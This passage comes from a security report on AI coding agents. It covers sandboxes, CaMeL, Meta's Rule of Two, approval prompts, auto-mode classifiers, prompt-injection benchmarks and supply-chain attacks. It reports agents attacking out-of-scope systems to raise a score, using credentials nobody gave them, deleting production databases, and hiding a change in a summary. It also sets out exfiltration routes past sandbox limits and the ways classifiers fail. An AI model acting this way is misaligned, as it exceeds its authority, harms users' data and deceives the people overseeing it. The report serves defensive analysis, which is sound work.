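At OpenAI, the agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, so misunderstanding explains less of their behavior. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

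The remedies differ accordingly. Irregular could have caught the configuration error by trying to reach the internet from inside the test. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That statement would have been less likely to stop agents that had already recognized they were out of scope and were pursuing a better score. OpenAI now rewards its models during training for reporting an impossible task or stopping safely.

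The two production losses do not fit neatly under any of these causes. Lemkin's instruction was clear, and neither agent is known to have been trying to maximize a score. The PocketOS agent, like the one in the OpenAI case, did meet an obstacle and use a credential nobody had given it for the task.

### Whether the tests predict ordinary use

The test results may not apply directly to a company's coding agent. The models had instructions to hack something, and they ran without many of the safeguards in commercial products. OpenAI also let some agents work for far longer than its products allow. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and surrounding software of its Codex product could cut a model's tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the level in the test setup. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude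 did.

Both are the vendors' own claims. OpenAI's figure is also relative, so a customer would need the starting rate and the number of runs to work out the remaining risk. If a hundredfold reduction applied directly to the 700 agents in the attack, seven would be left, and in the attack only one agent was needed to find the Hugging Face credentials, which it then shared with the others.

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, wrote after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Meta and Google have since disclosed incidents too. The four disclosures are weaker evidence of a pattern than they seem, because three of the four developers were affected by the same supplier's problem. However, they suggest that models from different developers will use an open connection if a task appears to require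 it.

It is also too early to conclude that newer models are safer. Only the most recent of the three Anthropic models stopped when it recognised a real target, and it had already broken in by then. The company cautions that this was not a controlled comparison.

The two production losses are a better guide to ordinary use than the tests, because Lemkin and PocketOS were customers using products on general sale to build and run their own software. Many of the safeguards missing from the tests would have helped them little. There is no obvious reason for a classifier that looks for hacking to block a customer's agent from deleting a database in the customer's own account with a valid token, since the agent is not attacking anyone and the request looks the same as one the customer might have made on purpose.

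## Isolation: sandboxes, network limits and narrow credentials

Isolation removes an agent's access, whereas Jason Lemkin's code freeze was only a request to the model. If the operating system, the network or the access token does not permit an action, the agent cannot carry it out, whether a prompt injection or its own mistake led it to try. In the blast-radius formula, isolation lowers r, the number of systems each installation can reach.

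### How Claude Code and Codex restrict commands

Both agents use restrictions built into the operating system, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A sandboxed command can write only to certain folders and cannot connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the programs a command starts, such as package managers and test runners, inherit its limits, so a command cannot escape them by launching another program.

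The defaults below come from Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | Yes |
| What can commands read? | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer |
| Where can they write? | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project folder and temporary folders |
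| What can they contact? | Nothing until someone approves an address | Nothing, because network access is off |
| Does it work on Windows? | Only inside WSL2, a Linux environment | Yes |

Both sandboxes also protect some files inside the project folder, including the agent's settings and Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically). An agent that could edit these files could give itself more access or arrange for its code to run later outside the sandbox.

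Claude Code sends permitted traffic through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each requested address against a list. Codex has a similar filter, but it is off by default. A user who turns on network access but not the filter gives the agent's commands access to the whole internet.

The weakest default is the broad read access. With either sandbox on at its default settings, an agent could still have read the stray token that led to the loss of PocketOS's database, although its request to the hosting provider would have needed approval. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credential files to block, so customers have to name each one. They can also "mask" a key, so that the agent's commands get a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real key only into requests to approved addresses.

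### Exceptions, fewer prompts and past flaws

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so a sandbox rule that stops commands from reading a key file does not stop Claude's file-reading tool. MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. The altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace would also have run outside the sandbox, because the editor loaded it directly.

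When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may also retry it outside, usually after the user or an automatic check approves. If a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. A company that relies on the sandbox for security should use central settings to disable these retries and prevent Claude Code from starting without a working sandbox.

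The main benefit for users is fewer interruptions, because the agent can run routine commands without asking. TrueFoundry, which sells infrastructure for AI systems, reports that the sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. That figure does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox blocked.

Sandboxes also break some tools. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database drivers cannot connect from it. Developers can exempt a program from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full access. Anthropic warns that if an exemption covers a script in the project folder, Claude can rewrite the script and then run it outside the sandbox.

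Sandboxes have had flaws. Anthropic's documentation describes two that recent versions of Claude Code have fixed: a project's settings could override a user's ban on retries outside the sandbox, and an approved web address could lead to a private service on the user's computer. OpenAI says its check against a similar trick in Codex reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had also escaped their network limits through a previously unknown flaw, so a sandbox should not be the only protection for important keys.

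### What each kind of isolation shares with the computer

A company can isolate the whole agent instead of restricting only its commands. Isolation methods differ mainly in what they share with the host, the computer they run on. Sharing the kernel, the core of the operating system, matters because a flaw in it can let a program escape.

| Type | What it separates | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
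| Operating-system restrictions | Selected folders and network addresses | The kernel, the user's account and any files left readable |
| Container | The agent and its tools, in their own file system | The kernel, and any folders or keys the user passes in |
| Virtual machine | The agent, its tools and a separate kernel | The physical machine, and any folders or keys the user passes in |
| Remote workspace | The whole session, on another computer | Nothing on the laptop directly, but any repository or account the user connects |

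Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest form of isolation, but the access a user gives an environment can matter more than its type. A container that can control Docker on the host is effectively not isolated from it, and code in a virtual machine that holds a production key can still delete production data. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container without Codex's own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login.

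In Anthropic's remote workspaces, the user's GitHub token stays outside the virtual machine, and the session gets a narrower credential. OpenAI's remote version of Codex first installs the project's components, with access to the internet and any secrets the customer has supplied. It then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the internet before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from a misled agent, but a malicious package such as the altered LiteLLM could still steal them during installation.

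None of these options hides the work from the AI vendor.

### Terok

Vyskočil and colleagues at first thought that a container would be enough to protect their computers from coding agents. They soon found further problems and built Terok, an open-source environment with four safeguards:

- Each task runs in its own container.
- A firewall blocks outgoing connections unless the user has approved the address.
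- The agent works on a local copy of the repository, and a person decides which changes to forward to the real one.
- A vault outside the container holds the keys, and a proxy adds them to requests as they leave.

The vault also protects the key the agent uses to contact its own AI model. The agent needs this key for every step, but if it could read the key, it could also leak it.

Terok lets the agent work for long periods without supervision while a person reviews only the result. But Vyskočil and colleagues admit that checking the code is "certainly not trivial", especially if the agent tries to hide something.

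Terok's design assumes that nothing escapes the container, and it does not try to protect against a compromised host or a dishonest AI vendor. Terok can use small virtual machines for stronger separation, but this mode is still experimental. Vyskočil and colleagues describe how each safeguard should work but do not report any test attacks against the finished system.

### An example: fixing a bug

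Suppose a company wants an agent to fix a rounding error in its invoicing program and run the tests. The agent has to read a customer's bug report, which could contain a prompt injection. The company could set these limits:

| Resource | What the agent gets | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Files to read | The project and the development tools | The rest of the home folder, and any secrets stored in the project |
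| Files to write | The source code, the tests and a temporary folder | Git hooks, pipeline settings and the agent's own settings |
| Network | The AI vendor's service, an internal store of approved packages, and a relay to one repository | Every other address |
| Repository key | Permission to update one working branch for one hour, with the relay holding the key | The main branch and all other repositories |
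| Release | Nothing | Merging and publishing, which a person controls with separate keys |

Existing products can enforce much of this. A sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets Codex write to two project folders, blocks files that often hold secrets and lists the permitted addresses. But it also permits all of GitHub's subdomains. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub can let data leak out, and the Nx malware uploaded its victims' files to GitHub. This report's example therefore uses a relay that reaches only one repository.

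If the key leaks despite the relay, a thief could use it only until its one-hour limit expires and could change only one unreleased branch.

### What a misled agent could still do

If the bug report misleads the agent, the agent still cannot read the developer's cloud keys, contact the attacker's server or publish a release. It could delete the files in its working folders, but the company could restore them from the repository.

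A sandboxed agent could also write harmful code. It might fix a rounding error, add a hidden weakness and adjust the tests so that they all pass. No sandbox can block this, because writing code is the agent's job. The person who approves the release has to catch the weakness, and should read the code itself. In NVIDIA's test of Codex, the summary left out the hidden change.

The harmful code may run before anyone approves it. A developer who tries the fix on an ordinary laptop runs it outside the sandbox, and so does a build pipeline that tests every new branch. The reviewer should read the change before running it, or test it under the same limits as the sandbox. The pipeline's test job should hold no secrets and, unlike Cline's triage job, share no cache with the job that publishes releases.

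The agent could also send data through a service it is allowed to use. The limits in the example leave at least three such routes:

- The agent could hide the source code in requests for invented package names. If the internal store passes unknown names on to a public registry, the data leaves the company. The store should serve only the packages it already holds.
- The injection could include the attacker's own key for the same AI vendor. The agent could then upload files to the attacker's account at an approved address. A relay that accepts only the company's key would prevent this.
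- If the repository is public, anything the agent adds to its branch is public too.

Restricting the type of request does not prevent all data leaks. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option that limits Codex to requests meant for reading. This stops many uploads, but a web address can itself carry data, as the image addresses in EchoLeak did.

The attacker could therefore still get the invoicing code, which may be a serious loss. But the damage would be limited to one project, whereas the same injection on an unrestricted laptop could expose every account the developer uses.

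### CaMeL: planning before reading

Isolation limits what a misled agent can reach. Other designs try to stop outside text from choosing the agent's actions in the first place. The best known is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the system works in four steps:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order.
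2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan.
3. A second model handles outside text, for example to find a date in an email. It has no tools, so an injected instruction can change only the answer it returns.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Before every tool call, fixed policies check these labels and allow or deny the call.

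Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be emailed to a colleague. A hidden instruction in the notes could distort the summary, but it could not add a second email, because the plan contains only one. But if the plan takes the colleague's address from the notes, an attacker could replace it with another. A policy would then have to block the email because the new recipient has no right to read the notes.

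### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance.

Tests in 2026 support the security claim but found much greater drawbacks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 and let four attacks through. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 31% of tasks and averaged 27 seconds per run, compared with about 4 seconds for the paper's own system. Each paper promotes a competing system, and *SecureClaw* ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have lowered its score.

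The policy checks probably explain part of the difference. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but succeeded in only 18 of 48 ordinary runs. With them off, it succeeded about twice as often, but a few attacks got through. A buyer should therefore check that a product's security and task-completion figures come from the same settings.

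CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on professional tasks divided among several agents, with no policies switched on. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

They also adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents, where CaMeL reduced the share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 had resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, so for that model the test could show only CaMeL's drawbacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model in a large separate study.

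In the few attacks that got past CaMeL, one agent copied outside text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as a trusted request. Sending the data separately from the instructions stopped all of these attacks, but lowered performance on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

CaMeL's data tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues show that a secret can influence an unlabelled value, and that an attacker who can make the system retry often enough could extract a secret one bit at a time. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. That version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and altered images still fooled it, even with a resource-intensive extra check.

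CaMeL is a poor fit for the bug-fixing agent. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of its failures on ordinary tasks come from having to commit to a plan before seeing the data. A coding agent, like a programmer, often has to see why a test failed before deciding what to do next. CaMeL is better suited to office tasks with predictable steps, such as sending a summary to a named colleague.

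It also offers little protection when the user wants the agent to follow a document. Garby and colleagues built a system on similar principles, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent did what the user had asked, so a person would need to check the payment details.

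### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in 2025, is a simpler rule that a designer can apply without rebuilding the agent. It says that within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

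If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but the rule's third property also includes changes such as deleting files, so it addresses damage as well as theft.

The bug-fixing agent has all three properties, since it reads a stranger's report, works with private code and updates a branch. The rule therefore requires supervision. The review before release provides some, but it comes too late to stop data from leaving while the agent works. A stricter setup would install the packages beforehand, let the agent connect only to the AI vendor, and have a person copy the finished change to the repository.

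The rule has no attack rate to compare with CaMeL's, because the result depends on which property a designer removes and how completely. The rule is easy to apply in principle, but removing a property can make an agent much less useful.

The rule guards against prompt injection but does little about an agent's own mistakes, so an agent can satisfy it and still do serious damage. Replit's agent is not known to have read any hostile text, so it had only two of the three properties when it deleted Lemkin's data.

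Designers can also misjudge which properties an agent has. Cline's triage job had all three, because it could reach the publishing keys through the shared cache.

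## Approval prompts, automatic command checks and the model's resistance to injected instructions

Isolation limits what a misled agent can do. Vendors also build three controls into their products to prevent the harmful action: approval prompts, automatic checks that replace those prompts, and training that makes the model less likely to obey injected text. In the blast-radius formula, these lower p, the share of installations that carry out a bad instruction. Each relies on a person or a model judging correctly, so none brings p to zero.

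### What the user sees

When a coding agent is about to run a command that its settings don't permit, it pauses and shows the user the command. The user can allow it, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop prompting for similar commands. To decide, the user has to predict what the command will do, often from a single line.

The command shown in an approval prompt may not reveal much. If it starts a script, the prompt shows the script's name but not its contents, and the script may start other programs. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports that Mozilla's security researchers showed in mid-2026 that a repository with no malicious code could lead an agent such as Claude Code to compromise a developer's machine. The article gives no reply from Anthropic. The researchers recommend that agents show what a command will execute as well as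 its text. This would help, but an agent cannot always work that out before the program runs.

Sometimes no approval prompt appears. AWS's security bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (7 October 2025) lists three such problems, found by outside researchers, in Amazon Q and in Kiro, Amazon's AI code editor.

| Product | What could happen without confirmation | Version that asks first |
|---|---|---|
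| Amazon Q Developer | Commands that search files or display text could lead to an attacker's code running | Language Server 1.22.0, 17 July 2025 |
| Amazon Q Developer | Network lookup commands could leak data | Language Server 1.24.0, 29 July 2025 |
| Kiro | Changes to settings files could lead to an attacker's code running | Kiro 0.1.42, 1 August 2025 |

In some cases, invisible characters could also disguise the commands in the first row. The Kiro fix applies only in Supervised mode, so it does not protect people who use the more independent Autopilot mode. AWS lists Kiro 0.1.42 as both affected and fixed, so customers are safer with a later release.

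A vendor that exempts a harmless-looking command, such as a file search, from approval prompts makes a security decision for every customer. Other vendors have made similar mistakes. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Cursor versions before 2.3 that let some basic shell commands run even when the user's list of permitted commands was empty. In GitHub Copilot, text hidden in a project's source files could get the agent to turn on automatic approval for itself.

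### How repeated requests weaken attention

Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

For an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

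About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. The testers were not working on their own code, and a developer with a production database at stake might read more closely. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automatic check its default. Still, these weaknesses would have to be very large to account for the whole gap.

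Many developers avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. About 43% of active users of the command-line version have a rule that lets the agent run programs in a language such as Python without asking, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that users read the plans. A company can make better use of its developers' attention by asking them to approve only actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data or publishing a release.

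### How an automatic check decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides on most commands in place of the user. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The process has four steps:

1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo.
2. A fast classifier gives a yes-or-no answer on most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
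3. A slower check reconsiders anything the first one flagged, this time reasoning before it answers.
4. If the slower check also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

The classifier compares each action with more than 20 rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, turning off logging or bypassing review. It then checks whether the user authorised that action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, does not authorise deleting a batch of them from the shared repository. Searching for other credentials after a failed login also counts as going too far, and the agent at PocketOS did something close to this.

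The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, but not the agent's explanations or the outside text the agent has read. Injected instructions therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. But the classifier also can't identify where the agent got its information. It might allow the kind of merge that Choi and colleagues obtained with false data, because the action would match the user's request.

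A separate check scans outside text before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection.

### Missed actions and needless stops

Published error rates for auto mode vary enormously:

| Test cases | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Claude Code at Anthropic | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 17% | – |
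| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 11% | – |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the classifier | 7% | – |
| 253 actions in an outside test | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

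The slower check accounts for many of these misses. The fast classifier alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it needlessly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more missed actions to get far fewer interruptions.

The Apollo figure, from an AI safety company that Anthropic worked with, shows how a classifier can improve when its vendor learns from attacks. The miss rate was 12% before the improvements. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

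The last row comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of a test with 128 scenarios. The scenarios varied in how many objects a request covered and how important the affected systems were. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission. Some of these never reached the classifier, because auto mode exempts actions such as edits inside the project. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the excessive actions it was supposed to check.

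BestHub argues that the 81.0% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, which is reasonable because the test cases differ. The outside test appears to concentrate on cases where permission is unclear, which is also where Anthropic found most of its misses. It may also have used an older classifier than the one Anthropic now ships. The outside result is still a useful warning for a company whose developers often give vague instructions.

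Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work, so the comparison doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference.

Auto mode is a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise skip every approval prompt. Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each command carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

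### Injection tests on current models

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Since 2025 these cards have included more detailed figures on prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July. The results come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which tests injections hidden in material an agent reads.

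| Model | Success on one attempt | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | – | 20.8% |

The figures for Meta's and OpenAI's models come from a competitor's card and predate GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. The card also reports that, without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This matters for attacks like the one on Nx, where the malware's request looked like the user's own. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos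 5.2* (2026) announced two further models.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) cites a figure of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacks adapted to the model's responses, with 200 attempts per scenario. For browsing, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. The headline goes further than the evidence, since a new kind of attack could still work. The article also mentions OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

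A model's resistance to injected instructions can vary widely with how it is used. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards. When it operated a computer through the screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. After 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A buyer who saw only the coding result would have greatly underestimated the risk of using the model for office work.

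Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test whole products in July 2026. The test used 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. A successful attack could have led to stolen data or fraud.

| Product and model | Automatic check on | Automatic check off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

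For Codex, the check appears to have stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test gives little evidence of how much the check adds in Claude Code, because the models alone resisted almost all the attacks. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models it tested. It also used its own browser connection, without the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. OpenAI updated its automatic check shortly before Anthropic published the results.

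### AIShellJack

Independent researchers found much higher success rates. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes AIShellJack, a test system the researchers built and used on Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102. They wrote 314 versions of instructions covering 70 known attack techniques and placed them in a coding rule file, a list of project conventions that developers often download from strangers. They then asked the agent to tidy up a program and recorded which commands it ran.

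| Editor and model | Attacks that succeeded on the same project |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Cursor's rates ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across five projects when it chose the model automatically. The same Claude model resisted injected instructions better in Copilot than in Cursor, so the software around a model affects its resistance.

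Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the harmful command, even if the command did not finish. In a sample they checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had been fully carried out. In a smaller test of 20 attacks, removing the wording that made the instructions sound necessary reduced the successes to one or none.

These rates are not a good estimate for current products. The models date from the first half of 2025, and the researchers switched off every approval prompt. They also ran each test only once. In their May 2026 article, they repeat the 2025 figures and do not test newer models.

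The gap between 84% and the newer figures of a few per cent probably overstates the progress. Coding agents are meant to follow rule files, so malicious instructions in one are harder for a model to detect than those a benchmark hides in a web page or an email. Until someone repeats AIShellJack on current models, companies should treat a downloaded rule file as carefully as downloaded code.

### Why one success rate is not enough

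An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt has a chance q of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. The 1% rate is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an attacker combining several known techniques had a 1% success rate in Anthropic's testing, and describes that rate as a meaningful risk.

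The formula assumes that earlier failures don't change the next attempt's chance of success. Real attempts often break this assumption, as Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The measured rates come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% chance, independent attempts | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
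| Opus 4.5, if attempts were independent | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |

The measured rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, a 1% average could mean that the attack always succeeds in one scenario out of 100 and never succeeds in the other 99. Repeating the attack would then leave the rate at 1%.

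Attempts are also not independent if an attacker learns from each refusal and improves the next attempt, which raises the chance of success above the original 1%.

Companies that use the same model with similar settings also share a risk, as customers of a single supplier do. If an injected instruction works at one company, the same wording will probably work at others.

The same problem affects estimates for two controls used together. Suppose an injection misleads the model 1% of the time and the automatic check misses 7% of the resulting actions. If the two failures are unrelated, both occur in 0.07% of attempts. Anthropic tries to keep them unrelated by hiding outside text from the automatic check, but both controls can still fail on the same attack. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute reported that an outside codebase could lead both Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program with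 their automatic checks switched on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the researchers informed both companies, but includes no reply from either.

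## Release checks, logs, revocation and duties to report

Sandboxes, approval prompts and well-trained models all fail sometimes, and the damage depends partly on how long the failure lasts. Companies can shorten a failure by checking releases before installing them, keeping logs of what their agents do, and cancelling stolen keys quickly.

### What a provenance record proves

Many software projects no longer keep a permanent key for publishing. They use trusted publishing, in which the build pipeline proves its identity again for each release. On npm and GitHub it works like this:

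1. The maintainer tells npm which repository and which workflow (a file of pipeline instructions) may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived identity token that names the repository and the workflow.
3. npm compares the token with the maintainer's entry and accepts the upload if they match.
4. The workflow uses the same identity to obtain a certificate from Sigstore, a public signing service, and signs a provenance record.

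The record proves that a particular pipeline built the file from a particular repository. Neither someone who publishes an impostor package nor a thief who has only a publishing token can produce such a record for the genuine project, which is why the fake releases of Nx and Cline had none. npm installs packages without a record, so the record protects only companies that set their own rule, such as refusing a version that lacks one when earlier versions had it.

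### Harmful releases with valid records

On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of web development components, all with valid provenance records. SLSA (2026), which publishes the standard behind these records, traces the attack to a stranger's pull request. A pipeline job ran code from the request, which put altered components into a cache that the release job also used. When the release job ran, the altered code read the identity token from the machine's memory and published the packages itself. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

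The attackers used the same weakness in GitHub's shared cache that Khan had found at Cline, but they did not need a permanent npm key. According to Security Boulevard (2026), they published everything within 6 minutes and 35 seconds. A short-lived identity gives attackers less time, but this helps little when they are already running code in the release job.

The records were also accurate. They listed the correct repository and workflow, because the malicious code had run in the real pipeline. A customer who checked for the expected builder would have accepted the packages.

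SLSA grades build systems by level. At Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs a record of the build. Level 3 also requires that builds cannot alter each other's caches and that no build step can reach the signing key. Some reports, including Borecraft (2026), describe the TanStack records as Level 3. The SLSA project replies that npm's built-in records meet only Level 2 and that a true Level 3 system would have blocked the attack. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the written requirements rule out what happened at TanStack.

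SLSA Level 3 would not have stopped Amazon Q 1.84.0, because the malicious code was already in Amazon's repository when the build began. For such cases, SLSA has separate records of how each code change was made, including whether it passed the required review. A customer could refuse a release with unreviewed changes, although a reviewer can miss malicious code.

TanStack's pipeline logs recorded that both runs that published malicious packages failed because a test had caught a problem, yet new packages appeared on npm while the runs were in progress. SLSA suggests an alert for any release that comes from a failed run. Such an alert would have caught this attack within minutes, but an attacker could avoid it by letting the tests pass.

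### How long each incident lasted

Many companies now wait a day or more before installing a new version, hoping someone else will discover a malicious release first. The table shows whether a 24-hour wait would have helped in the earlier incidents.

| Incident | Exposure | Would a 24-hour wait have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| Nx | About 5 hours | Yes, if the wait covered editor extensions too |
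| Cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours | Yes |
| Altered Claude Code extension | About 11 hours | Yes |
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | About 6 days | No |
| Drift | About 10 days | No, because the attacker used stolen tokens |

The Drift figure is how long the attacker spent copying data, and the others are how long a store offered the bad version.

Likhith claims that most attacks of this kind are discovered within 24 hours of a malicious release. His company, StepSecurity, sells a check that enforces a two-day wait by default. The table mostly supports his claim, but it omits any malicious release that nobody has found yet.

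Waiting before installing a new release also relies on other people to find the malware. StepSecurity's scanner flagged Cline 2.3.0 without relying on a victim, but the LiteLLM malware was discovered because it crashed a machine that had installed it. If every company waited a day, discoveries like that would come a day later. An attacker could also write malware that stays inactive for a week.

A waiting period that a developer sets for one project may not cover background downloads, such as those by the Nx Console extension. It is therefore better for a company to enforce the wait in the internal store from which all its machines install packages.

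The main drawback of delaying updates is that security fixes arrive late. A company with a strict 24-hour rule would have waited a day for the clean version of Amazon Q. A seven-day rule would have avoided the malicious version, but would have held back every other urgent fix for a week. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends a short review period with a faster route for urgent, verified fixes. The company should confirm such a fix in the vendor's advisory, since an attacker can also describe a malicious release as urgent.

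Customers of a SaaS platform cannot usually wait at all, because the vendor updates its own servers for everyone.

### A study of coding-agent settings

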